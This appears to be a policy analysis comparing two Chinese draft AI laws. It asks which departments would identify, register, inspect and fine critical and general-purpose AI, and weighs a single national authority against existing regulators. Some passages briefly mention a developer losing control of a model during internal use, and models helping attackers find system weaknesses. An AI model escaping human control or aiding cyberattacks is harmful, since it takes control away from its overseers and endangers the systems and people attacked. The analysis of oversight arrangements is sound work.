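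Article 61 sets out the general grading system behind these categories. It sorts AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it may cause to national security, the public or individuals. Unlike the test for the Negative List, Article 61 also covers harm from a model's mistakes in ordinary use.

The departments write the grading standards and adjust them as technology and uses change. If each department wrote its own, the health authorities and the financial regulator might grade the same model differently. The coordination mechanism could prevent this because Article 58 gives it a role in writing the grading rules.

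Special supervision of critical AI, in Article 62, is a task for "the State". It includes:

- identifying critical AI and announcing the results
- publishing a catalogue for buyers
- assessing products regularly, or commissioning outside certification
- carrying out random tests and inspections
- running emergency drills

No department is responsible for any of these tasks. This is the most serious gap in the draft, because the special duties depend on someone first deciding that an AI is critical.

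China already has a working model for such decisions. Under a 2021 State Council regulation, the regulator of each important industry identifies that industry's critical information infrastructure and notifies the operators. The public security ministry guides and supervises the work, and the CAC coordinates it. A similar clause in the Scholars' Draft would solve most of the problem for AI used in only one industry.

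### The hospital model under this draft

The company whose large model reads hospital scans and suggests diagnoses can begin development without a permit under the AI law. Before release, it must do an assessment that covers bias, effects on people's rights, ethics review and whether the safeguards are adequate. It can do this assessment itself and must keep the report for at least three years. Article 42 does not require it to send the report to anyone, and no department has to act at this stage.

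Health regulation still applies. Under Article 72, anyone who uses AI in medical services needs the licences that other laws require, and doctors may treat the AI's output only as a reference. The drug regulator would probably also have to approve the software as a medical device. The model would therefore need official permission under either draft, but under the Scholars' Draft that permission would come only from existing medical regulators.

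The model should then count as critical AI, since a patient could die if it misses a tumour. The health commission knows the hospitals and the drug regulator has the product's file, but the draft doesn't specify which of them should make the decision, or when. The company has no duty to nominate its own model, so hospitals could use it for months before the special duties for critical AI began.

Once the company receives notice that its AI is critical, it has 7 working days to register through a national AI supervision platform. "The department in charge of AI" then has 30 working days to record the registration or ask for more materials. The draft again does not identify this department, which could be the one that sent the notice or the one that runs the platform.

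The two periods add up to 37 working days, a little over seven weeks. A permit under version 1.0 of the Model AI Law takes about as long, but the product has to wait for it. Under the Scholars' Draft, hospitals can keep using the model while officials read the file, and Article 53 doesn't provide for refusing the registration. Officials therefore get information about the model but can't use registration to keep it off the market.

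Each year, the company assesses the model's security or hires someone else to do it, then fixes any problems and reports to "the main oversight department", presumably the health commission or the drug regulator. If the company extends the model from adults to children, Article 42 requires a new risk assessment because the change is significant. The company needs no new approval under the AI law, although the drug regulator's rules might require one.

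Suppose hospitals then find that the model misses tumours in one type of scan. The company must activate its emergency plan, repair the damage and report promptly. If officials suspect a violation, Article 65 lets them question people, copy contracts and records, and inspect premises. They can also seize equipment if they have evidence that it was used for an illegal purpose and the department's head approves. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law lets its office investigate but has no comparable list of powers.

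A county health bureau could use these powers, but only a provincial or national department could punish a serious breach. The largest fine would be 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, so a company with turnover of 2 billion yuan could pay 100 million. The department could also suspend the business and ban the responsible managers from senior posts for a time.

The health bureau and the local CAC office might both open a case. Under China's general law on administrative penalties, the authority that opened its case first keeps it, and a common superior decides if the two cannot settle a disagreement. The law also prohibits fining a company twice for one act, but two departments could still demand different changes to the model.

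An injured patient would not need to know which department was in charge. Under Article 85, the provider of critical AI must compensate the patient unless it can prove that it was not at fault. The provider of ordinary AI is liable only if it failed in a duty under the law. A department's decision to classify a product as critical could therefore greatly increase a company's legal risk. The draft has no article on challenging that decision, so the company would have to rely on general administrative law.

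### A general-purpose model that belongs to no sector

Suppose another company offers one large model that banks use to write reports, teachers use to mark essays and programmers use to write code. If the model is large enough, it is critical AI. Article 77 adds duties for what the translation calls AGI (artificial general intelligence). Developers must make it safe through value alignment (training a model to act in line with human values) and other technical means. They must also assess its safety regularly and report the results.

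The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", though the translation may suggest a system as capable as a person. Article 94 defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields. Many existing chatbots probably meet that definition, so Article 77 would matter as soon as the law took effect.

The developer reports its results to "the main oversight department for AI", but it is unclear which department that is. Each department supervises AI in its own field, and the model is not confined to one field. The CAC is the most likely candidate, because providers of public chatbots already file with it. But the industry ministry could argue that the model is an industrial product, and the science ministry could point to its own work on research ethics.

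The CAC would also be an imperfect fit. In Yang and colleagues' collection of essays, Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, observed that the CAC's AI rules deal with services because its functions are limited. Han wanted an AI law to cover products as well, including self-driving cars and surgical robots. A general-purpose model might therefore need another supervisor when used in a robot, even if the CAC supervised the same model in a chatbot.

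Cheng acknowledged the problem in the same collection. Citing a British government white paper, Cheng wrote that general-purpose models cover so many fields that they are hard to fit within any one regulator's powers, and that central coordination should be stronger. Article 58 provides for coordination, but developers also need to know which department to send their reports to.

A fault in such a model can also cause harm in a field its supervisor does not know. The hospital company might have built its diagnostic tool on the general-purpose model, and an update might have made the tool worse. The health authorities could deal with the hospital company but might have no authority over the developer. Under Article 90, the company that built the tool normally bears liability. The developer shares it only if it did nothing when it knew, or should have known, that the other company was using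 the model illegally. The health authorities would need help from whichever department supervised the developer to correct the fault at its source.

The departments' emergency work has a similar weakness. Article 63 requires them to collect and share security information, issue warnings, grade incidents and hold drills, but it is unclear whether they would write a joint emergency plan or separate ones. With separate plans, banks might have to stop using a faulty model while schools went on using it. That could be sensible, but only if the departments had first compared the risks and found that they differed.

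Some general-purpose models would fall outside the law because Article 95 excludes free and open-source AI, with no exception for critical AI. Han argued that the provider of an open model can hardly control what others do with it, and that extra duties would harm the open-source community. This is a fair argument against holding the provider liable for every later use, but a weaker one against testing a very large model before release, when its developer still has full control of it.

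The exclusion could be large, since DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers have released models for free download. The draft does not define "open-source", so it is unclear whether a model with public weights but secret training data would qualify. The Model AI Law's drafters also wanted to encourage open-source AI. In an interview with the European Chinese Law Research Hub, they described reduced liability for providers that could show strict governance and safety measures, a narrower concession than excluding open-source AI from the law.

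### Where the two drafts differ and overlap

| Question | Model AI Law, version 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules? | The National AI Office | Each department in its own field; the coordination mechanism and departments together on shared matters |
| Who identifies the riskiest AI? | The office leads, through the Negative List | "The State", with no department named |
| Who permits or registers it? | The office grants a permit before development and another before release | A department, not named, registers critical AI after identifying it; permits under other laws continue |
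| Who inspects? | The office; local AI authorities can also summon companies | Any main oversight department, national or local |
| Who fines? | The office, up to 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue for a serious breach | A main oversight department, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for a serious breach, at provincial level or above |
| Who settles disputes between departments? | No body by name; the office can order a state body to perform a neglected duty | The coordination mechanism can seek agreement but has no express power to decide |

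Neither draft has a good answer to the last question, so difficult disputes would still go to the State Council or the party leadership. The Scholars' Draft is somewhat weaker here because its Article 84 lets a department correct a state body that breaks the law in its own use of AI, but not one that supervises companies badly.

The Model AI Law would also require coordination. Its office would have to work with the health authorities on diagnostic models and with the financial regulator on lending models. In Webster and Zhou's forum, Mingli Shi described the office as both coordinating and supervising. That dual role would give it a stake in some of the disputes it was supposed to settle. A separate mechanism avoids that conflict, but it may lack the expertise and authority to settle disputes.

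The Scholars' Draft centralises some of the most technical work. Article 64 provides for a national assessment platform with a single framework and common test data and standards, and companies could connect to it to test their own models. Without the platform, the health authorities, the financial regulator and the CAC might each have to build tests for the same large model, and few of them could hire enough specialists to do that well.

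If a single body ran both this platform and the one for registering critical AI, it would hold the test results and the national register, and would soon know more about large models than most of the departments it served. It might become the leading AI regulator in practice. If that body were the CAC, the law would largely confirm its present role.

Under Article 68, the departments would also organise an expert committee with members from technology, law, ethics, social science and medicine. A shared committee could advise the health authorities on how a large model behaves and the CAC on medical risks. But it could not make decisions, and the departments it advised would choose its members. Version 2.0 of the Model AI Law also has a committee, but it deals only with ethics and is under the national authority.

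Wang and colleagues contrast central, precautionary control in the Model AI Law with flexible, sector-based regulation in the Scholars' Draft. This describes the drafts fairly, but legislators could decide who regulates AI separately from how strictly to regulate it. A single authority could register critical AI after release, and existing departments could require permits in their own industries. A person's view on permits therefore need not determine their view on a national authority.

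### How the drafters explain their choices

The drafters have justified light regulation much more fully than reliance on existing departments. In her essay for Yang and colleagues' collection, Zhang Linghan called China a "leading chaser" in AI and quoted Premier Li Qiang's remark that a lack of development is the greatest insecurity. She concluded that the law should reduce companies' duties and leave some room for error. Special rules for critical AI would spare ordinary developers, and grading standards that departments could update would avoid treating all AI alike.

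In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (*What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?*, 2024), Zhang also recommended a law of general provisions, with regulation that suits the present stage of development and improves step by step. Such a law leaves many details to later rules, which helps explain why the draft has no thresholds for foundation models. It doesn't explain as well why the draft leaves out which department registers them, since that is hardly a technical detail.

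When the draft came out, Cheng told Global Times that the EU's AI Act has four levels of risk, bans some uses and lists eight high-risk areas, while the Chinese draft focuses on a limited class of critical AI. Cheng thought the EU had taken a traditional approach of strict government regulation. The Model AI Law's drafters were more sympathetic and told the European Chinese Law Research Hub that the EU's tiered system had partly inspired their own.

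The Scholars' Draft and the Model AI Law also differ over foreign companies. Xu Xiaoben, who also helped write the Scholars' Draft, told Global Times that foreign companies would have no duties beyond those in current foreign investment law. The Scholars' Draft has no equivalent of the Model AI Law's citizenship rule for permits, so a foreign developer of a hospital model might find it considerably easier to comply with.

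Cheng's essay is the most revealing on institutions. Companies had told researchers that assessments of large models partly overlapped with ethics reviews, and that they could not tell how the two were related. Cheng wanted an AI law to unify assessment and review and to make clear which regulators were responsible. The Scholars' Draft begins to unify the system with its assessment platform, but it does not make clear which regulators are responsible.

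Cheng may have accepted this because the institutions could change. Cheng listed new bodies abroad, including the EU's AI Office and Spain's AI regulator, and argued that China's law should leave room to reform its coordinating bodies and try new ways to coordinate regulation. The Scholars' Draft would make such a reform fairly simple because it gives nearly all its supervisory powers to "the main oversight departments". If the leadership later created a national AI authority, legislators could rewrite Article 59 to name it and leave most of the other articles unchanged.

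## The case for a single AI authority

Supporters of a national AI authority think that China has too many AI regulators and that better coordination will not solve the problem. Zhou Hui makes the argument most directly. It runs as follows:

1. Several departments share authority over AI.
2. This causes gaps, duplicate procedures or disputes over territory.
3. Coordination among the departments does not cure these problems.
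4. A new body with real powers would.

One can accept part of this argument and still reject its conclusion. The Scholars' Draft, for example, starts from the same divided system but relies on coordination to make it work.

### "Nine dragons governing water"

Chinese writers call divided authority "nine dragons governing water" (九龙治水). In folklore, dragons control the rain. Traditional almanacs gave each year a number of dragons, and people believed that more dragons meant less rain because each left the work to the others. People later used the phrase to complain that several ministries shared water management, and then to complain about any subject with too many regulators.

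In DigiChina's forum on version 1.0 of the Model AI Law, Mingli Shi used the phrase to describe several bodies claiming authority over the same subject. That is nearly the opposite of the folk belief, in which nobody does the work. Both problems can occur in one government, since departments may compete for attractive tasks and avoid difficult ones. But evidence that departments compete doesn't show that they neglect work, so supporters of a single authority need to show which problem they mean.

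Zhou used the saying in his essay for Yang and colleagues' 2024 collection. The first of the six innovations he wanted in an AI law was a clearly identified authority. He wanted to govern AI at a higher level than the present rules do and to make regulation more predictable for companies.

Zhou's essay is a short outline of a draft law, so it understandably includes no example of two departments clashing over an AI company and no estimate of what duplicated supervision costs. That evidence has to come from elsewhere. Zhou also wanted the law to provide for coordinated supervision, so he evidently did not expect the new authority to work alone.

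### How far authority is divided

Several departments share authority over AI, and even scholars who do not want a single regulator see this as a problem. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei's *人工智能立法* (2024), a comparison of Chinese and EU legislation, lists uncertainty over who regulates AI among five weaknesses in China's approach. But Xu and Zhang recommend that central and local government share oversight with other participants, rather than leaving it to one national body.

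The departments' shares of the work are also very unequal. According to Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese bodies that deal with AI, the CAC has led the writing and enforcement of the binding rules. The planning commission, the NDRC, had only a limited role until ChatGPT came out. The leadership then apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but never announced this. Sheehan had heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group for this, but could not confirm it.

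China may therefore have two coordinators for AI. The CAC coordinates cybersecurity and privacy regulation under published laws, and the NDRC coordinates AI policy under an instruction that nobody outside the government has seen. A ministry might not know which coordinator to follow, and this is a better argument for reform than the number of departments. However, the two may rarely conflict if the NDRC handles broad policy and the CAC handles binding rules. Sheehan warns that bureaucratic rivalries are hard to understand from outside and calls parts of his own account informed speculation.

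The division of work between departments also changes. The science ministry led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews, but the industry ministry took the lead on the final AI regulation. The National Data Administration, created in 2023, took some power over data from the CAC. Its first director came from the CAC, an appointment that Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise. Changes like these make it harder for companies to know which department to deal with, although creating an AI authority would be another such change.

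### What the division costs

The best evidence of harm concerns duplicate procedures, such as the overlap between model assessments and ethics reviews that Cheng Ying reported. Under the ethics review rules that took effect in 2026, developers of models that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must go through an expert review organised by the authorities, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). The generative AI measures use almost the same test to decide which services need a security assessment and algorithm filing, so the procedures can overlap.

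A company that develops a public chatbot could need both an expert ethics review of its research and a CAC assessment before launch. The ethics rules include a measure to support AI activities that already have regulatory approval in a related field, which suggests that officials know reviews can overlap.

Two reviews can be useful because ethics experts may find a problem while the company can still change its design, and the CAC may find a different one in the finished service. They are most burdensome when both reviewers ask for the same evidence or want incompatible changes, but neither Zhou nor Cheng gives figures for how often this happens. A single authority might not remove the overlap. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law would create a new authority but still have companies follow existing national rules for ethics reviews and security assessments.

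There is some evidence that Chinese departments compete for control over AI. In 2024, the United States was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models. Foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Sheehan was told that parts of the Chinese bureaucracy competed to control the institute. The government eventually chose an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Sheehan understands to be under the NDRC.

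The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that the association mainly represents China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test advanced models independently at home. A supporter of a single authority could argue that departments fought over a new institution and ended up with a weak one. That may be right, but the account of the rivalry rests on private conversations. The government may also have wanted only a body to take part in foreign discussions, for which an association was enough.

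The evidence of gaps is weaker still. For most of the past five years, the CAC concentrated on the political risks of AI-generated content. But Sheehan reports that over about two years it and the bodies under it have also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Two of these bodies published a safety framework in 2025 that covers loss of human control. An existing regulator moved into a neglected area without reorganisation. However, a regulator that developed around online content may not have the right staff for this work, and a framework may not change what companies do.

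### The privacy law as a test of coordination

China has already tried coordination in a similar field. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 made the CAC the coordinator instead of creating the new privacy agency that Zhou Hanhua had argued for.

Shi, writing for DigiChina in August 2023, concluded that supervision was still fragmented. Legislators had known about this "nine dragons" problem when they wrote the privacy law, but it had persisted, and Shi saw that as a warning about AI.

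Her observation is accurate, but it is weaker evidence for the argument than it first seems. The law itself kept several supervisors, so their continued existence doesn't mean that the CAC coordinated them badly. Showing that would require evidence of conflicting orders, repeated inspections or complaints that no department would take.

Mobile apps provide some evidence that a developer can satisfy one regulator and still face action from another. In January 2019, before the privacy law, the CAC and the industry, public security and market regulators began a joint campaign against apps that collected personal data unlawfully. The industry ministry has also published its own lists of offending apps and ordered app stores to remove some of them. However, the joint campaign shows that four departments can agree on a common target without a new agency.

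Hunter Dorwart, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, knew of no case in which a regulator had enforced the privacy law's restrictions on automated decisions that harm individuals. These provisions are among the law's closest links to AI. Each department may have left enforcement to the others. But the law had been in force for less than two years, and regulators may have had other priorities.

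The DiDi case is evidence against this. The CAC fined the company on its own, partly for breaches of the privacy law, so shared supervision evidently does not prevent strong enforcement when the leadership cares about a case. It may be more of an obstacle in ordinary cases, where no senior official is watching and a department can reasonably hope that another will act.

Almost every shop, school and hospital holds personal data, and no single privacy agency could inspect them all, but far fewer companies develop large AI models. Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, had more than 7,000 companies in the broader AI sector at the end of 2025 but only 32 large-model registration projects (Song, 2026, *Zhuhai Sets Up China's First Local Government Bureau for AI Development*). A central authority could plausibly know the developers of large models well, although it would have much more trouble supervising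 everyone who uses them.

The privacy law is therefore moderate evidence that naming a coordinator is not enough. It does not show that stronger coordination would fail, because the law let the CAC coordinate other departments but not command them. We also cannot know whether the agency Zhou Hanhua wanted would have done better.

Some senior figures still think coordination can improve. In an article that China Daily reported in September 2026, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, called for closer cooperation among departments and an AI security supervision platform. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) reports that Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed a multi-department mechanism for AI security emergencies, with regular drills. They may be right, but a serving or former minister is less likely than an academic to recommend taking powers from ministries.

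### What a new office would need

Shi argued in DigiChina's forum that a new office would need explicit powers, along with limits on existing regulators. Without these, she expected the "nine dragons" problem to remain and thought the office might struggle even to get other departments to cooperate.

The office must gain powers, and the existing departments must give up those same powers. If the departments keep them, a company can get the office's approval and still face a separate investigation by the Cyberspace Administration of China. If the departments lose powers that the office does not receive, no agency can use those powers to deal with a dangerous product.

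Competition law shows that China can bring divided regulatory powers into one agency. Until 2018, the commerce ministry reviewed mergers, the NDRC handled price-related violations, and a third body dealt with most other abuses by companies. The government then moved all three tasks to the new State Administration for Market Regulation. A company accused of both fixing prices and dividing up a market no longer had to work out which agency was in charge.

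AI would be harder to separate from the departments' other work than competition enforcement was. The three competition agencies enforced one law, and each could give up its part without much effect on its remaining duties. The drug regulator can't give up diagnostic software as easily, because the software may be part of a scanner that it also regulates. If it kept the scanner and the AI authority took the software, the manufacturer would still have two regulators.

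Legislators could also meet Shi's second condition without a new authority. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview about AI legislation, Dai Xin of Peking University's law school said the law should clearly assign decision-making powers for each matter and set the procedures. It could, for example, put the CAC in charge of large models and the drug regulator in charge of medical products that use them. Companies would still deal with two bodies, but they would know which one was responsible for each decision.

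### Which harms existing law cannot reach

Qiheng Chen saw the proposed regulator as an attempt to avoid the turf battles in cybersecurity and data protection. But in DigiChina's forum, Chen started instead by asking what new harms AI creates that existing laws cannot deal with.

A few examples suggest that the answer is a fairly small group.

| Harm | Who can act now | What may remain uncovered |
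|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reveals someone's personal data | The CAC and other privacy supervisors | Little, though it may be unclear who should act first |
| An online shop's algorithm charges some customers unfair prices | The market regulator | Little in law, but the regulator needs technical skill |
| A diagnostic tool misses tumours | The health and drug regulators | A fault in a general-purpose model that another company supplied |
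| A model helps an unskilled person attack computer systems | The police, and the CAC if the model is a public service | Testing for this ability in models that the public cannot use |
| A developer loses control of a model during internal use | Ethics committees can review the research beforehand | Continuing supervision, since the generative AI measures exclude internal use |

The first two harms give little reason to create a new regulator. The others involve general-purpose models, whose faults can spread to many industries or appear before any product reaches the public. Those harms are a reason to create an authority with a narrow task, such as testing the most capable models and monitoring them after release. The National AI Office in Zhou's draft would have a much broader remit, since the law would cover all AI research, supply and use.

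The risk of cyberattacks has also become more urgent since Chen wrote in 2023. In the article that China Daily reported, the state security minister warned that some countries and organisations could now use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems and carry out sophisticated attacks. Police powers over the attacker are of limited use once an attack has damaged a power grid. This is a strong reason for someone to test capable models before release.

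But legislators could address Chen's question without creating a new authority, either by giving the CAC the power to test models or by putting a specialist institute under an existing ministry. A separate authority would be better if it could hire stronger technical staff, or if the CAC's concern with political content kept distracting it from other dangers. Both conditions are plausible, but a gap in the law doesn't establish either one.

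### A party commission and the precedent of the CAC

A new state regulator could still lose a dispute with a powerful ministry. One solution would be to put a central party commission or leading group on AI above it, but no named scholar or official appears to have publicly proposed this arrangement. aisafetychina's selection of AI safety proposals from the March 2026 annual meetings of the legislature and the national political advisory body includes no such proposal.

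The lack of a public proposal is weak evidence of what leaders discuss in private. The public usually learns of reorganisations of party bodies only after the leadership has agreed on them, and scholars who draft statutes have little reason to publish proposals for restructuring the party. The party also caps the number of its bodies, so an AI commission would have to compete for a place.

Existing commissions already share much of the responsibility for AI. Sheehan describes three of them. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, now chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which the CAC serves. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission, and the science ministry acts as its office. The NDRC has close ties to the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs.

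The CAC and the NDRC therefore have different patrons. An AI commission that brought these leaders together could settle disputes between the two agencies, which is probably the best argument for creating one. But the leaders already meet in the Politburo or its Standing Committee and could settle important disputes there. A commission would help more with the many disagreements too small to reach that level, if it had an office with time to deal with them.

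The creation of the CAC shows how quickly such an arrangement can gain power. In 2014, six months after the party's leading group first met, a government decision gave the reorganised internet office authority over online content. The Cybersecurity Law followed only in 2016. If the CAC is a guide, an AI authority would not have to wait for an AI law, and one created by law alone, without prior political backing, might start out weaker than the CAC did.

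The high political rank of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) helped it write rules and punish companies, but did not give it sole charge of its field. Although the party's general secretary headed its leading group, the CAC struggled at first to control better-resourced agencies, and the industry and public security ministries kept important powers over the internet. Its party connections also made it harder to hold to account.

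In 2014, the leadership also strengthened an internet office that had existed since 2011. The closest equivalent today would be to give the CAC or the NDRC a larger role in AI. A separate AI authority would have to take powers from the CAC, which is far stronger than the 2011 office was. The party also built on an existing body in 2023, when it made the science ministry the office of the science commission instead of creating a new administration.

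### One body to promote and regulate AI

One objection to the National AI Office's double role is that an official whose success depends on the industry's growth will hesitate to delay its most important products. The official may also have spent two years helping the company whose new model would be delayed.

Governments have separated such roles before. The United States split up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, partly because critics thought it could not both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. China's Ministry of Railways both ran the trains and regulated them until the government separated the two roles in 2013.

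The objection also applies to the present system. The industry ministry both promotes AI companies and helps regulate them. CCTV's *信息量密集！围绕人工智能 多部门最新部署* (2026) reports that the NDRC plans to speed up innovation, widen the use of AI, advance the AI law, and set up a system for risk monitoring, warnings and emergency response. Sheehan links the NDRC's coordinating role to the leadership's alarm at how far China had fallen behind the United States. The NDRC may therefore find it hard to recommend delay.

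Making one body responsible for both safety and development may also prevent excessive caution. A regulator responsible only for safety is blamed for accidents but not for useful products that never appear. A body with both jobs has to consider both accidents and missed products, and can warn developers about a problem while it helps them. Zhou's essay for Yang and colleagues similarly describes safety and development as goals that support each other.

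The danger of a conflict of interest depends mainly on money and incentives. The National AI Office would have no subsidies or computing power to hand out under version 1.0, so it would have less reason to favour particular companies than its description suggests. The objection is stronger against making the single authority the NDRC, which has considerable influence over funding and leads the campaign to spread AI through the economy. A single body that both promoted and tested AI could reduce the conflict by keeping its testers separate from its promotion staff and publishing the test results.

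### The local AI bureaus

Some local governments have already set up their own AI bodies. Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province, opened an AI bureau in September 2025. Zhuhai and Guangzhou's Haizhu district, both in Guangdong province, opened AI development bureaus in December. News reports disagree about whether Wenzhou or Zhuhai came first, because Wenzhou's bureau also manages data and Song does not count it as a body devoted only to AI.

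The bureaus look like small versions of a national authority, and officials make similar arguments for them. Yu Lihui, a representative of the Haizhu bureau, told Xinhua (2025) that the bureau would help with "fragmented management", scattered resources and a lack of strategic coordination. But the work Yu described was attracting companies, planning for new technologies and finding uses for AI in fields such as fashion design. Wenzhou's bureau writes the city's AI development plans and coordinates computing power, data and algorithms.

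Ma Yanxin, a legal scholar at South China Normal University, told Song that the bureaus do not regulate. He thought they were useful because AI companies need electricity, land, data and staff, which different departments control. Qiu Weiming of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association told Xinhua that dedicated bureaus would also help with safety, ethics and privacy. Qiu did not explain how, and Ma's description fits the bureaus' announced tasks better.

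More AI bureaus have followed. Shunde, a manufacturing district of Foshan, opened one for embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) on 28 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *“人工智能局”相继挂牌，在下一盘什么棋？* (2026). Xie Hui's *多地“人工智能局”挂牌，如何办成实事？* (2026), a commentary in favour of such bodies, describes how Shunde introduces robot developers to factories that could use their products. Xie notes that a company might otherwise have to approach the science, industry, planning, finance and data departments separately.

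This is good evidence that divided government can inconvenience AI companies, but it concerns companies that want help. A company benefits from a single office that can find it electricity and customers, but may not want one that can refuse its product. An office with that power would also need investigators and testers rather than staff who make introductions. The bureaus are therefore a weak precedent for a national regulator.

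The bureaus show that a new body can add to the problem it was meant to solve. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee under the industry ministry, warned in Song's report that the bureaus' duties must not overlap with those of other agencies, and that more departments are not necessarily better. Ma thought most cities did not need a bureau.

The bureaus could also affect how a national authority worked. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law provides for local AI authorities in cities with special economic zones, which include Zhuhai. The city would probably be tempted to give that role to its existing bureau. If it did, the officials who had recruited an AI company to Zhuhai would decide whether to order it to suspend a dangerous service. In Haizhu, which plans to spend 310 million yuan (about US$44 million) a year on promising young AI companies, officials might also be protecting the district's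 investment.

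## The case for working through existing departments

Supporters of leaving AI with China's existing departments point out that its dangers depend on where people use it. A mistake by a diagnostic model can kill a patient, while a mistake by a program that writes advertisements usually only costs money. The health and drug regulators already understand medical mistakes. China also already has laws and filing procedures that apply to AI, whereas a new authority would take months to set up and might interrupt enforcement. AI changes so quickly that an authority designed in 2026 may not suit it a few years later.

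Hardly anyone has made the full case for working through existing departments in public. Most scholars and officials on this side have argued for slower legislation and said little about agencies, so they support the existing departments less directly than they may seem to.

### Delaying a law and rejecting an agency

The clearest advocate of going slowly is Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as Zhou Hui. In a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi recommended making rules first where the need is urgent and passing laws once a subject is mature. China would regulate AI field by field and adopt a single AI law later. He thought narrow rules dealt well with industries' actual problems, and that a law covering every use of AI might end up containing only empty principles. Meanwhile, national legislators could learn from court cases, local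 legislation and pilot programs.

Zhi wants legislators to understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the present rules work before they pass a national law. There is no measurable threshold for that understanding, so an opponent of legislation could always claim that China had not reached it. But Zhi also wants algorithm filing and security assessment, which now rest on departmental rules, to eventually have a higher legal rank. He wants clearer law on data ownership and on who is liable when AI causes harm. He does not discuss which body should run any of this.

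In an interview with the newspaper, Dai Xin of Peking University praised the tools that regulators had developed for social media, online games and e-commerce, and thought regulators could reuse them for AI. But Dai also recommends a framework law that would assign decision-making powers for each matter, and that law could give them to a new body as easily as to an existing one.

Some of the legislature's staff also seem to have preferred small steps. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Ng of Concordia AI reported that a senior official of the National People's Congress had suggested using existing regulations flexibly and running local trials before any national law. Ng did not name the official, who may have been Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission. Wang gave a speech in 2024 and later based an article on it, which MLex's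 *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) presents as a mixture of new priorities and earlier thinking. Both the official's suggestion and Wang's article were about how and when to legislate. The preference Ng reported may also be out of date, since the State Council's 2026 plan calls for faster work on comprehensive legislation.

Yao Xu, who heads the secretariat of an AI governance centre in Shanghai, goes further than Zhi. In a 2026 Fudan University interview, *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach*, Yao called an all-encompassing law "by no means the best path" and recommended quickly adjusting China's existing rules.

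| Person | A comprehensive AI law | Existing rules | A new agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi Zhenfeng | Later, when conditions are right | Use them fully, then raise the legal rank of some | No stated view |
| Dai Xin | Yes, as a framework | Reuse tools from other online industries | No stated view |
| Senior legislative official, 2024 | Not immediately | Apply them flexibly, with local trials | No reported view |
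| Yao Xu | Against an all-encompassing one | Adjust them quickly | No stated view |
| Cheng Ying | Yes, in broad terms | Unify overlapping reviews | Leave room to reform the coordinating bodies |

None of the five rejects a national authority outright. China can also decide whether to create an authority separately from whether to pass a comprehensive law. The Scholars' Draft relies on existing departments under a comprehensive law (Articles 58 to 60). The leadership could instead create an authority first, as it did with the CAC. However, an authority without a law would have trouble introducing permits, so a long delay to the law would probably weaken the authority.

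### What sector regulators know

In an essay for the 2024 collection by Yang and colleagues, Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor in Chongqing, explained why AI needs different rules for different uses. Self-driving cars raise the question of who pays for an accident, face recognition raises questions about personal data, and generative AI raises questions about copyright. Zheng expected an AI law to settle some common problems and leave the rest to laws on particular uses. It would need clauses that defer to those laws on market entry and supervision.

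Other contributors to the collection agreed on much of this. Cheng would leave the testing of self-driving cars and liability for medical AI to legislation for those industries. Yang Jianjun, of Northwest University of Political Science and Law in Xi'an, wanted separate safety provisions for courts, hospitals, news, cars and other settings, and any new law to be consistent with existing laws on data and cybersecurity. *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, similarly warns that people who call for early, strict regulation of everything tend to treat AI as uniform, although systems differ in maturity, ability and setting.

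Industry regulators have used their knowledge of their sectors to write rules for AI. Ling Bin and Ma Runyi of Peking University collected several examples in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (2025), a comparison of AI governance in China, Britain, the United States and the European Union. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator required carmakers to get approval for software updates to automated driving systems, so that nobody could hide a defect with an update. An official who had never handled a vehicle recall might not have thought of this rule. The two regulators also stopped carmakers from advertising driver assistance as self-driving and made them report failures. The central bank had issued a standard on algorithm risks in finance four years earlier, and the health and drug authorities had issued guidance on classifying diagnostic software.

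A new body would need time to learn what existing departments already know. Ling and Ma make this point about Britain, whose government decided in 2023 not to create an AI regulator and asked the existing ones to apply five common principles. The EU did create new bodies, including an AI Office that had few staff in early 2025, when it was trying to agree a code of practice with hundreds of interested parties. A new Chinese office could have similar problems, although it would not have to find a consensus among 27 countries, as the EU's did.

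Knowing an industry is different from knowing how a large model works. The drug regulator, the central bank and the transport authorities could each hire specialists in large models, but they would all be competing for the same few people.

The Model AI Law does not propose replacing the departments. Their sector expertise is a reason to keep them, but it does not settle whether the National AI Office would add enough to justify a second approval for an AI model used in hospitals.

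### Models with no home sector

General-purpose models are the hardest case for existing departments, since no industry regulator is responsible for them. Cheng, who helped write the Scholars' Draft, acknowledged this.

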